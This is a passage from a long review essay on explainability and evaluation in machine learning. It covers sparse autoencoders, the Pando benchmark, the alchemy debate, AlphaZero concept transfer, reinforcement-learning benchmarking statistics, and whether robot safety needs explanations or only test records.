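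The web-text SAE scored only slightly worse on the usual quality measures. On chat data, it accounted for 75% of the variation in the activations, compared with 81% for the chat SAE. Kissane and colleagues suspect that harmful requests are so rare in web text that a feature for them would barely improve an SAE trained on it. A researcher with only the web-text SAE might have concluded that the model had no refusal feature. Similarly, an SAE trained on a robot's successful attempts might have no feature for a plate that is slipping.

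The experiment used one small model and one SAE per dataset, and a much larger SAE might do better on web text. Kissane and colleagues also find the result encouraging, since choosing suitable data solved the problem. But this works only if researchers already know what they are looking for. Other evidence suggests that data isn't the only problem. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose titled *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, 2025) studied features that represent whether a model can answer a question, and found that simple probes on the activations outperformed SAE features.

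### Pando

The refusal direction was a useful check because researchers already had good evidence of what it did. Zhong and colleagues extended this idea with Pando, a benchmark of 720 language models whose decision rules the team chose.

Each model makes a yes-or-no decision from ten facts, for instance whether to buy a car given its brand, colour, price and other details. The rule for each decision is a small decision tree that uses one to four of the facts. The team trained a small model, Gemma 2 2B, on 100,000 examples of each rule and kept only models that made the right decision more than 95% of the time. A third of the models learned to give their real reasons, a third learned to cite facts that had nothing to do with the decision, and a third learned no explanations.

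The team then tested how well an AI investigator could work out each rule. The investigator saw ten of the model's decisions, sometimes along with the output of one interpretability method for them. It wrote down a rule, which another AI system used to predict the model's decisions in 90 other cases. Without the limit of ten, the investigator could have learned the rule from the decisions alone, and looking inside the model would have seemed pointless.

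The table shows the share of correct predictions. The first two rows are black-box methods, which use only what the model says and decides.

| Extra information | No explanation | Real reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
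| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model for its reasons worked best when it gave the real ones. Otherwise, the best internal method was relevance patching, a refined version of gradients. It beat the best black-box method by 3.3 percentage points for models without explanations and 3.7 for models with false ones. Plain gradients helped a little less. The other internal methods gave no reliable benefit: the logit lens (which translates a middle layer's activations into words), SAE features, and circuit tracing (which follows influences through the network). Each figure has a margin of error of about two points, so small differences in the table mean little.

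A simple program with no access to the network scored 78.5% on the models with false reasons, almost the same as relevance patching. It assumed that the rule was a decision tree and took a vote among all the trees that fit the ten decisions. Knowing the form of the rule therefore helped about as much as looking inside the model, but nobody knows what form the rule takes in a VLA.

Relevance patching was better at identifying which facts mattered than at recovering the exact rule. For models without explanations, it scored 78.4% at naming the right facts, while an investigator that saw only the decisions scored 61.6%. It also helped more when decisions were scarce, leading by about ten points when the investigator saw only three decisions. This may matter for robots, because each trial takes time.

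Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any internal method can help:

$$\text{gain in accuracy} \leq \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

*I* measures how much information the method's output *W* adds about the model's decision *Y* on a new case *X*, given the decisions already seen (*D*) and the model's stated reasons (*V*). If *I* is 0.005, the best possible investigator gains at most five points from *W*. If *W* only repeats what the investigator could have learned by asking the model, both *I* and the gain are zero.

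This fits what the team found in the methods' scores for each fact. Whether a fact was part of the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in scores with relevance patching, but about 2% at most with the SAE methods. The logit lens scores depended mainly on which fact was being scored. They reflected the mention of a price in the text, whether or not the price affected the decision.

The test may have been unfair to SAEs. Zhong and colleagues used SAEs from a public collection for Gemma 2, and Gemma 2's developers had trained those SAEs before anyone added the rules. Based on the refusal experiment, we would expect such SAEs to miss something added later. Training SAEs on the altered models would be a better test, though it would take more work.

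### The trouble with known answers

To mark explanations right or wrong in a benchmark, researchers need to know the model's real reasons, which they don't know if they trained it in the normal way. They can instead build a model around a known rule, but it may be unlike the models people use. For example, a VLA that learned from demonstrations of folding laundry probably doesn't decide by checking two of ten labelled facts.

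Even in Pando, Zhong and colleagues know only which facts should change a model's decision, not how the network computes that decision. They don't claim that the networks store their rules as decision trees.

Pando answers the complaint that it is unrealistic by claiming to give a lower bound on difficulty. If methods struggle with ten labelled facts and a simple rule, they are unlikely to succeed on real models. This argument is good as long as the artificial task is easier in every way that matters. For ready-made SAEs it may be harder, because the rule was added late. The argument also applies only to failures, so relevance patching's gain of about four points on small decision trees is very little evidence of how it would do on a VLA.

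Karimi (2026) instead argues in *Position* that every system has a right answer, which lies in its causal structure. On this view, researchers can test an explanation of an ordinary model without planting a rule in it, because they can change parts of the model and see what happens. This seems right for neural networks, where they can change any number. But it only lets them check one claim at a time. The complete causal structure of a VLA would be a list of all its calculations, which wouldn't help anyone understand it, so researchers would still have to decide which simpler description counts as correct.

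Researchers can also test their methods on a real system that people already understand. In 2017 the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods from their field to a 6502 microprocessor, which engineers understand completely. The results looked sensible but did not explain how the chip works. The study was a useful warning about the methods, although a chip designed by engineers is quite different from a network that learned from data.

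Robotics may offer a partial way to test whether an explanation is true. Researchers could train one policy on demonstrations where a can always stands in the same place, and another on demonstrations where its position varies. They could move the can to confirm that only the second policy follows it, then check whether an explanation method can distinguish the policies using their activations. Both would be ordinary vision-language-action models trained by imitation, without an artificial rule. Injecting recorded activations into the last layers would probably fail this test, because it would send either arm back to the old spot. The known answer would still be about behaviour, but it would concern a shortcut that real policies seem to learn.

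### Foundations before methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues think explainability researchers should have agreed on what an explanation should achieve before inventing methods. For their ICML 2026 paper, they had a language model answer questions about 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined any goal for their explanations, and only 11% included a user study. The team checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 22, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the contrast is large.

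The practitioners surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues reported similar problems. They had used 40 methods among them, and more had chosen a method because it was easy to implement (53%) than because rigorous research supported it (29%). About 44% didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, but about three-quarters said the methods had helped at least moderately. The researchers caution that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that earlier research found people enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

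Some researchers want authors to define what they are explaining and for whom, make claims that an experiment could refute, test whether the explanation is faithful, name a concrete use, and evaluate the explanation with the people it is for. In *Position*, Bordt, Raidl and Von Luxburg (2025) compare explanations to statistics to show why the definition matters. A correct average income can be the wrong answer to a question about what a typical person earns. Similarly, a correctly calculated gradient may not tell us what a robot was looking for.

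The strongest objection is that deep learning developed in the order that Moshkovitz and colleagues criticise. Researchers found architectures and training methods that worked, and theory still doesn't fully explain why. Research on explanation might also reach agreement through many ad hoc attempts. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that progress in deep learning was clear because predictions became measurably better. Without such a measure, they expect more explanation methods to add to the confusion.

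Their reply is convincing about the past, but Pando suggests that the signal can be built. Relevance patching, a recent method, beat plain gradients on Pando in all three conditions. The objection predicts this kind of progress, but nobody could have measured it until someone defined the task and built the test, which Moshkovitz and colleagues would count as foundational work. The two sides are closer than the paper's title suggests, since Moshkovitz and colleagues don't want a pause in developing methods and exempt research on model internals whose main aim is scientific understanding.

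In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, a blog post about the paper he co-wrote, Srinivas (2026) hopes that the field will eventually have a shared challenge like ImageNet, the image benchmark that guided computer vision for years. Such a challenge would have the same risks as any benchmark. An AI agent has already spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve scores on Pando, and it gained one or two points over relevance patching. Methods tuned this way might get better at finding decision trees without getting better at explaining robots.

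Srinivas also wonders whether researchers have made any quantifiable claims about models that have held up. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* contains a good candidate. MolmoBot's action expert has 36 connections to the vision-language network, and copying activations suggested that the one at layer 24 mattered most. If so, the robot should work with that connection alone. A version trained with only this connection averaged 45.6% success over 3,000 simulated attempts, compared with 46.9% for the full model. The researchers also cut the released model down to a single connection and trained it a little more, after which it reached 44.5% with layer 24 but only 17.8% with layer 12.

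The prediction could easily have failed, and it was useful because the smaller design needs a third less computation. But layer 12 was the only alternative the paper tested. The target's location might still be available in later layers, so comparing against layer 30, for example, would be a harder test of whether the paper had found the right place.

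## Whether research should be judged by understanding as well as performance

The MolmoBot researchers' main achievement was to work out which connection mattered. The robot with one connection succeeded slightly less often than the full model, so a reviewer who judged papers by success rates alone would have little reason to accept work like this. Machine learning researchers have argued for years about whether reviewers should judge papers this way, most famously in December 2017.

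### The alchemy debate

That month, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received a "test of time" award for an older paper at NIPS, the conference now called NeurIPS. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. A blog post, Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, summarises the complaint as too many tricks that work well but that researchers barely understand. Rahimi and Recht (2017), in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, then clarified what they wanted. Their argument is roughly this:

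1. The field's practical success has outrun its understanding of its own methods.
2. "Experiment" has come to mean beating a benchmark, or trying things until something works.
3. Methods that nobody understands break unexpectedly and are hard to build on.
4. Simple, controlled experiments can explain them, even without new mathematical theory.
5. Researchers should therefore put more effort into justifying their methods.

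One of the speech's examples was a network whose training broke down when the software changed how it rounded numbers. A colleague later found the cause. Adam, a popular training method, keeps a running average *v* of squared gradients, and at step *t* it corrects this average by computing

$$\hat{v}_t = \frac{v_t}{1 - \beta_2^{\,t}}$$

The new procedure rounded the setting *β*₂, normally 0.999, to 1, so the software divided by zero. Rahimi and Recht conceded that this was an ordinary bug and less worrying than two other examples. In one of those, adding the same numbers in a different order could lead training to a very different solution. The correction weakens the speech a little, but it's a good example of what they were asking for, because anyone who knew the cause could predict which other settings would fail.

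Yann LeCun, who was then the director of Facebook's AI research lab, called the comparison with alchemy insulting and wrong. The argument of LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, has four main steps:

1. Understanding is a good thing, but inventing new methods is also an important goal.
2. Working devices have almost always come before the theory of them, because theorists study simple things until a complicated one proves useful.
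3. A preference for methods with theoretical guarantees once led the field to abandon neural networks for more than ten years, although they worked.
4. Attacking the field for its lack of theory could do the same kind of damage again.

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. LeCun objects to a demand for theory, but Rahimi and Recht mostly want better experiments. LeCun's reading of the speech was understandable, though, because Rahimi had accidentally left out a sentence saying that batch normalisation, one of the tricks he criticised, works amazingly well.

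The remaining disagreement is about how to divide effort. In a 2018 news report reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2018), LeCun worries that moving too much effort toward understanding could slow innovation, and Recht replies that the field needs both. Rahimi and Recht say they want more justification without reducing invention. But researchers have limited time, so this is possible only if more people join in or if understanding a method makes the next one easier to invent.

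### Testing the historical cases

LeCun gives five examples of devices that preceded their theory. The table adds what people already knew when they built each one.

| Device | Theory that came later | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| Telescope (1608) | Modern optics | Medieval studies of light and vision |
| Steam engine (1712) | Thermodynamics | Experiments with vacuums and air pressure |
| Aeroplane (1903) | Modern aerodynamics | Measurements on gliders and model wings |
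| Radio (1890s) | Information theory | Maxwell's theory of electromagnetic waves |
| Electronic computer (1940s) | Computer science | Turing's theory of computation |

Radio is a poor example of technology preceding theory. Maxwell's equations implied in the 1860s that electromagnetic waves should exist, and Hertz produced them in the 1880s, before anyone used them to send messages. Information theory did come later, but radio's inventors didn't need it. Turing's work also came before electronic computers, although it's less clear how much their builders relied on it.

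The steam engine and the aeroplane fit LeCun's pattern much better, but they also support Rahimi and Recht. LeCun compares the alchemy speech to criticising James Watt for not being Carnot, the founder of thermodynamics. Watt had no such theory, but he measured how much steam the existing engine used and found that it wasted most of it reheating the cylinder at every stroke, which led him to the separate condenser. The Wright brothers' early gliders produced less lift than published tables predicted, so they built a wind tunnel and compared about 200 small wings. Both Watt and the Wrights ran controlled experiments to find out why a machine was disappointing, long before the theory was complete.

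LeCun's account of neural networks is harder to check. Computers and datasets were far smaller in the 1990s, so neural networks might have lagged behind even if everyone had liked them. But their later success is a good argument for judging research by performance. In 2012 a neural network won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin, and much of computer vision switched to neural networks within a few years. Because all the entries were scored the same way, people who distrusted neural networks could see that one had performed better. If every method had been required to come with an explanation, neural networks could not have won acceptance through their scores alone.

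This history therefore suggests that reviewers shouldn't require a theory before they accept that a method works, but it gives them no reason to undervalue an experiment that shows why the method works.

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave what his subtitle calls a "lukewarm" defence of alchemy in *Is this really science?* (Kolter, 2024), a keynote at a NeurIPS workshop on scientific methods for understanding neural networks. A partial defence is easier to sustain than LeCun's complete rejection of the word. Rahimi and Recht had said that they meant alchemy as a way of getting practical results, not as an insult. Real alchemists did make useful discoveries, but they were badly wrong about why their recipes worked.

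### The bitter lesson

Another famous argument for performance comes from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) looks back over 70 years of AI and finds a recurring pattern. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a system, which helps at first and satisfies them, but progress then levels off. Eventually a more general method overtakes the system by using far more computation, which keeps getting cheaper.

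Sutton's first two examples are chess, where massive search beat the world champion in 1997, and Go, where search and self-play succeeded about 20 years later. His other examples are speech recognition, where statistical methods beat ones based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and computer vision, where learned networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. The history isn't quite as one-sided as the essay's conclusion, because, as Sutton notes, modern vision networks still use convolution, which builds in the assumption that the same pattern can appear anywhere in an image.

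This is a claim about how to design systems. In notes on the essay, Nielsen also reads it as a warning against building expert knowledge into them. If the claim is right, it counts against some robots that are interpretable by design. For example, the medicine-bottle robot depended on hand-programmed basic actions, and Sutton would expect a large network with enough data to outperform it.

Researchers can still study what such a network has learned. A team can train a policy with no built-in knowledge of soup or kitchens, then run experiments to find out whether it follows the tin, without adding any human knowledge to the policy. Sutton's own objection to building in our discoveries is partly about lost understanding, because he says it makes the process of discovery harder to see.

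Sutton writes in the essay that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that we should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. If this also applies to trained networks, nobody will ever write a short and complete description of one, which fits the limited progress with VLAs so far. A partial explanation can still be useful, and some of the best evidence for this comes from a system built much as Sutton recommends.

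### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. It chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used probes to recover many familiar chess concepts from the network, although it had not been trained on human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that people didn't already have.

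One argument for understanding doesn't depend on safety or on building better systems. If a program plays a game better than every human, it may contain knowledge that humans don't have. People can't learn that knowledge from the program's rating, which only measures how well it plays.

The team started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. From each position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rejects. The team looked for a direction *v* in the network's activations that separates them:

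$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^+ \geq v^\top z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t$$

Here *z*⁺ stands for the activations after *t* moves of the preferred line, and *z*⁻ for those of a rejected line. Minimising the sum of the absolute values in *v* favours directions that use few activations. Suppose the preferred line gives activations of (5, 2) and the rejected one gives (1, 2). Only the first activation distinguishes them, so *v* should point along it. (A *v* of all zeros would satisfy the formula as written, so a working version has to require some minimum gap.)

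Most of the resulting directions were useless, so the team filtered them in two ways. They first tested whether each concept was teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then tested for novelty, keeping a concept only if activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than activations from human games could. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

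Four grandmasters then tried to learn the surviving concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 preprint of the study by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

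| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Reported gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. The last row is slightly inconsistent, because 7 of 15 would be a gain of 9 points, but the reported gain of 6 points fits 7 of 16.

A more important problem is that the reported standard error looks too small. The grandmasters solved an average of 0.85 more puzzles per concept after studying AlphaZero's lines, and Schut and colleagues give this figure a standard error of 0.12. The grandmasters improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Each change is a whole number of puzzles, so any set of changes that fits those counts has a standard error of at least about 0.3. The average gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard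 errors above zero, rather than seven. This is still decent evidence of improvement, but it's much weaker than the paper claims.

It's also unclear what the grandmasters learned. They might have picked up the specific concepts, or they might have realised that strange-looking moves tended to solve the puzzles. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility, though they think players this experienced are less susceptible to it. A control group could have settled the matter by studying AlphaZero's moves in random positions before taking the same final test. The team didn't run this comparison with people, but they did run it when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, and the concept positions worked much better than random ones.

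The individual puzzles are more persuasive. In one, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the black king, so several moves later White could sacrifice the queen and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster called the idea clever. The same player solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of the four new ones afterwards.

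Nobody, including the researchers, could put the concept into words with much confidence. The players learned it from examples, much as people can learn a simulated taxi's rules by watching it avoid mud. The study is therefore better evidence that people can acquire a machine's knowledge than that researchers can state it.

The study didn't make AlphaZero any stronger, so a leaderboard would have shown no progress. Yet the knowledge was worth having only because AlphaZero already played so well, which limits how far the argument applies to robots. Nearly everyone can pick up a tin of soup better than a VLA can, so there is little reason to expect people to learn about grasping from one. The reasons to study a VLA are to repair it, improve it and predict when it will fail.

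### The cost of a trustworthy ranking

Even someone who cares only about performance has a reason to want other kinds of experiment, because ranking algorithms reliably takes a great deal of computation. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) measured how much in *Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*. They ran eight standard algorithms on 14 small, classic problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. They trained each algorithm on each problem about 334,000 times and treated the results as the truth. They then drew small samples from these runs, as if a research group had been able to do only 10 or 100, and checked how often the usual statistics gave the right answer.

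A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, but with few runs, the intervals often didn't contain it. When every problem was given equal weight, they became reliable only with at least 100 runs of each algorithm on each problem. Highly cited papers have used one, three or five runs. Even with 100 runs, the average interval was 0.15 wide on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1, so the intervals for algorithms with similar scores still overlapped.

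Counting every problem equally can also favour an algorithm that suits most of the problems chosen. The team therefore tried a stricter method that sets the weights so that no algorithm can rank first merely because the weighting suits it. This widened the intervals to about 0.18. Finding the best algorithm could then take 1,000 or more runs per problem, unless one algorithm was clearly better on every problem.

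The computing time grows quickly. Running eight algorithms 100 times each on 14 problems takes 11,200 training runs. If each run took an hour, one computer would need about 15 months, or almost 13 years if each algorithm ran 1,000 times on each problem. Small classic problems take much less than an hour, but modern ones can take far longer. Jordan and colleagues conclude that researchers should soften their claims about rankings and stop treating benchmarks as the only evidence for an idea.

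### Experiments that test an idea

Their alternative is what they call scientific testing, which means controlled experiments designed to show how an algorithm works. They demonstrate it on exploration, the problem of getting a learning agent to try new things. One common approach pays the agent a bonus for unfamiliar actions:

$$\tilde{r} = r + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}$$

Here *r* is the ordinary reward, *n* is the number of times the agent has taken action *a* in situation *s*, and *β* scales the bonus. With *β* at 5, the bonus is 5 the first time the agent takes the action and 0.5 the hundredth time. Another approach restarts the agent in places it has rarely visited.

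The team compared the two approaches in a small simulated building with four rooms. A reward of 5 was 10 steps from the start, and a reward of 10 was 17 steps away. When *β* was too low, the agent settled for the nearer reward. When *β* was 5, the agent almost ignored both rewards until the bonus had worn off. Restarting got agents into the far room more often whatever the value of *β*, and it improved their choices across more of the building. A benchmark would have ranked the two methods according to whichever *β* the researchers happened to pick, without showing that *β* was the reason.

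Surprisingly, none of the methods came close to the best possible estimates of future reward. Jordan and colleagues suspect this is partly because the learning step size never shrank, which another experiment could test.

A four-room grid is very different from a kitchen, so findings from the grid might not hold there. LeCun compared a preference for well-understood methods to searching for lost keys under a street light because that's where one can see. Windows on Theory agrees that this is foolish if you only want the keys, but argues that someone who wants to map the area can sensibly start where the light is. Researchers still have to check whether what they learn in well-understood cases also holds in less understood ones. Jordan and colleagues see benchmarks as a way to check that an idea still works outside a carefully controlled setting.

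Tests of an explanation can also need fewer attempts than a ranking does. A standard rule of thumb for comparing two success rates is

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}{d^2}$$

where *n* is the number of attempts with each policy, *p̄* the average success rate and *d* the difference one hopes to detect. Distinguishing a robot that succeeds 97% of the time from one that succeeds 98% of the time takes about 3,900 attempts each. Researchers who want to know whether a policy follows a moved can are free to choose a scene where the possible answers are far apart. If one kind of policy would succeed 86.5% of the time and the other 10.5%, about seven attempts each are enough. Not every hypothesis makes such different predictions, and Jordan and colleagues don't promise that scientific tests will always be easier to analyse.

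These tests are already fairly common. Jordan and colleagues examined 144 non-theory reinforcement learning papers from NeurIPS 2022 and found that 131 (91%) included a benchmark comparison and 51 (35%) included at least one scientific test. Benchmarks are close to compulsory in the field, unlike tests of how a method works. This fits Castro's complaint about the incentives in Atari research.

### When the stated reason is wrong

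*Scientific Experiments in Reinforcement Learning*, a shorter opinion piece also by Jordan, gives an example of what can go wrong when a paper reports only scores. Most game-playing agents learn to estimate the average future reward of each action. In 2017, a method called Categorical DQN instead learned the whole range of possible rewards. Its developers presented this as a better way to estimate value, but their experiments measured only performance. Other researchers then proposed several more ways to represent the range and claimed better scores for each.

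In later experiments, the advantage appeared only with neural networks. It came from the richer features the network learned rather than from better estimates of value. Researchers had therefore spent several years refining a method without knowing which part of it helped.

Both sides of the alchemy debate could cite this case. The method worked before anyone understood it, as LeCun would expect, and rejecting it in review for lack of an explanation would have been a mistake. But the wrong explanation probably also led researchers to less useful later work, as Rahimi and Recht would expect.

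The case suggests the rule that a paper claiming only that a method works needs good evidence that it works, but can say that the reason is unknown. A paper that also claims to know why needs an experiment that could have shown its explanation to be false. *Google AI Expert*, a news article about the debate, reports that Rahimi and several colleagues later proposed similar checks, such as removing the parts of an algorithm one at a time to see whether it still works. The rule would be much less demanding than requiring every paper to explain its results, and it would also allow papers that explain an existing method without improving it.

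### What the reviewing rules say

The NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines already let reviewers value a paper for the understanding it provides. Under these guidelines, originality doesn't require a new method, and a paper that offers new insight by evaluating existing methods is "equally valuable". Reviewers also consider whether a paper demonstrably advances understanding. A theory paper needs no experiments and doesn't have to beat any existing method.

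There is a separate category for negative results, but the result must be surprising, be supported by deeper analysis than a report of a failed experiment, and change how researchers approach an important question. The paper doesn't have to offer a fix. A paper showing that high-scoring robots miss objects that have moved could probably qualify, at least if it was the first to show this. The NeurIPS handbook for authors has no category for explaining an existing system, so most papers of that kind would go in the general one.

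NeurIPS now tells reviewers of competition proposals that a strong competition should produce scientific insight and "not just a leaderboard".

Other venues are less clear. The review form at AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, gives empirical results similar to baselines as an example of a contribution that is not significant. Taken literally, this would count against a careful study that explained a method without changing its score. The form also lists strong theoretical insights as significant and lets reviewers mark the question as not applicable, but an explanation based on experiments fits neither option well. ICML has published as position papers some papers that propose no new algorithm, including the one by Jordan and colleagues.

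Reviewers may not follow the rules, and they can still check scores more quickly than explanations. Some reforms therefore focus on the reviews themselves. Since October 2024, ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers on language processing, has let authors report common faults in reviews, such as dismissing work as unoriginal without citing any earlier work. The senior reviewer who oversees the paper decides whether the report has merit. This could help authors challenge a careless rejection of an explanatory paper, but it can't give reviewers the time or expertise to judge the explanation.

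The written standard at NeurIPS is thus already close to what Rahimi and Recht wanted. The 2022 survey can't show whether reviewers follow it, because it counted only accepted papers. A better test would compare acceptance rates for submissions of similar quality that do and don't improve a score.

### Rewarding explanations without rewarding stories

The most serious objection to giving explanation more credit is that researchers would respond by writing more persuasive stories about their results. Untested stories are already common, as Atrey and colleagues found when they checked claims based on saliency maps. If a convincing account of a robot's behaviour could get a paper accepted, a researcher with a weak result would have a strong incentive to write one. Benchmarks became popular because funders had heard too many impressive explanations. A success rate can mislead too, but the robot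 must at least complete a task, such as putting soup in a basket.

This is a strong objection to judging explanations by how convincing they are. It is a weaker one if reviewers judge them by what they predict, which is one of the three standards that Lee and colleagues propose. Forecasters have a simple way to grade predictions, called the Brier score:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

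For each new case *i*, *p* is the probability that the explanation gives to some outcome, and *y* is 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a paper claims that a policy follows the named object, and therefore predicts a 90% chance that the arm will reach the soup in each of ten rearranged scenes. If the arm succeeds in eight, the score is 0.17. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time would score 0.25. If the arm succeeds in only six, the paper's score is 0.33, which is worse than guessing with no explanation. A vague explanation can't get a good score because it doesn't give a probability.

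Researchers who choose the scenes for testing their own explanation can pick easy ones, so a reviewer or a rival group should choose the scenes after the researchers have written down the explanation. Its predictions also have to be more accurate than a simple rule, not just better than chance. If the robot succeeds in nearly every scene, for example, always predicting success will be right nearly every time.

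A large model trained on thousands of a robot's attempts might forecast its failures accurately without helping anyone understand them. In the Pando benchmark, a program that did not use the network's internals predicted its decisions almost as well as the best method that did. Reviewers would have to check whether the forecasts follow from the stated explanation, ideally by having someone who had only read the paper make the forecasts. If the scores began to affect careers, researchers would also tune their work to them, as they do with other benchmarks. An explanation written to predict how a robot performs in rearranged kitchens might not help predict how it performs in a workshop.

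These measurement problems are familiar, and they aren't obviously worse for explanations than for success rates. Robotics may be a good field for testing explanations by their predictions, since a trial such as moving a tin of soup takes little effort and the outcome is usually easy to see. A journal could start by asking researchers who explain a policy's behaviour to publish ten predictions about scenes they haven't run, and have another laboratory run them.

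## Whether safe use requires explanation or only tested reliability

Suppose a factory owner has to decide whether to let a robot arm work beside people. She could demand an explanation of how the arm chooses its movements, or she could ask only for its test record. If a good enough test record would justify letting the arm work there, an explanation shouldn't be required, however useful it is to researchers.

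### The case for tested reliability

The best-known argument for relying on tests comes from medicine. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors routinely use treatments they can't explain. They have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century, although it's still uncertain why it works, and they used aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew its mechanism. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, quote other writers who give the diabetes drug metformin and gastric bypass surgery as further examples.

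London thinks these doctors were right, because a careful trial can show that a treatment works even if nobody knows why. Theories about the body are often wrong, so the trial usually deserves more trust than the theory behind it. A convincing theory can even do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because it seemed obvious that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, and changed their minds only after trials showed otherwise.

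If safe use requires only tested reliability, a hospital should choose a diagnostic system by its measured accuracy. On this view, patients would die if the hospital chose an interpretable system that missed more tumours. London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend interpretability against this charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*. The charge assumes that the interpretable system is less accurate, which Rudin denies for many kinds of data.

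Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 papers on whether medical AI has to be explainable and found neither agreement nor a trend toward it. They are mostly sympathetic to London, but they find the case against unexplained AI compelling for systems that act on their own. They complain that many critics treat every unexplained system as if it acted on its own.

That exception covers most robots. A doctor can compare a suggested diagnosis with other evidence before acting on it, but a robot arm that generates its next 50 movements at once will probably carry out several of them before a person can object.

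### What a clean test record shows

If a robot fails with probability *p* in each independent attempt, its chance of getting through *n* attempts without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The table applies this rule to an arm that picks up 1,000 objects a day.

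| Attempts without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures this would allow |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 150 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 10 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 in about three years |

The rule is close enough for planning, though slightly too cautious for small numbers of attempts (the exact bound for 20 is 13.9%). The owner might be satisfied with 300 attempts if a failure means a dropped tin, but if it means a crushed hand, she would want something like the last row, which would take nearly six years at one attempt a minute.

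More test attempts also help only if their mix of conditions resembles the factory's. Suppose an arm always fails in dim light, and one in every 1,000 test attempts takes place in dim light. The arm then has a 74% chance of getting through 300 attempts without a failure. If it does, testers will correctly conclude that its failure rate under test conditions is below 1%. But if the factory is dim for a fifth of the working day, the arm will fail about 20% of the time there.

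### Why a model's test results may not transfer

Drug trials have this problem too, but London's critics, quoted by Blackman and Veerapen, think it is worse for learned models. Doctors usually expect a drug to have a similar effect outside the trial, whereas a model can do badly in another hospital in the same city. In the critics' example, a system for detecting diabetic eye disease had outperformed expert ophthalmologists during its development, but at a hospital in Thailand it couldn't grade many images because the lighting was poor. This failure was fairly harmless because the staff could see that they had no result. The same weakness is less visible in robots. VLAs that score above 90% can fail almost completely once someone moves the objects.

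An accurate model can also be dangerous to act on. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a system for predicting deaths from pneumonia that rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. This was true in the hospital's records, because doctors had sent those patients straight to intensive care. If doctors had used the prediction to decide who needed intensive care, they would have turned away patients whose lives that care was saving. Testing the system on more records from the same hospital would have confirmed its accuracy without revealing this danger. The team preferred a less accurate but more readable model, in which they could see how asthma affected the predictions and correct it.

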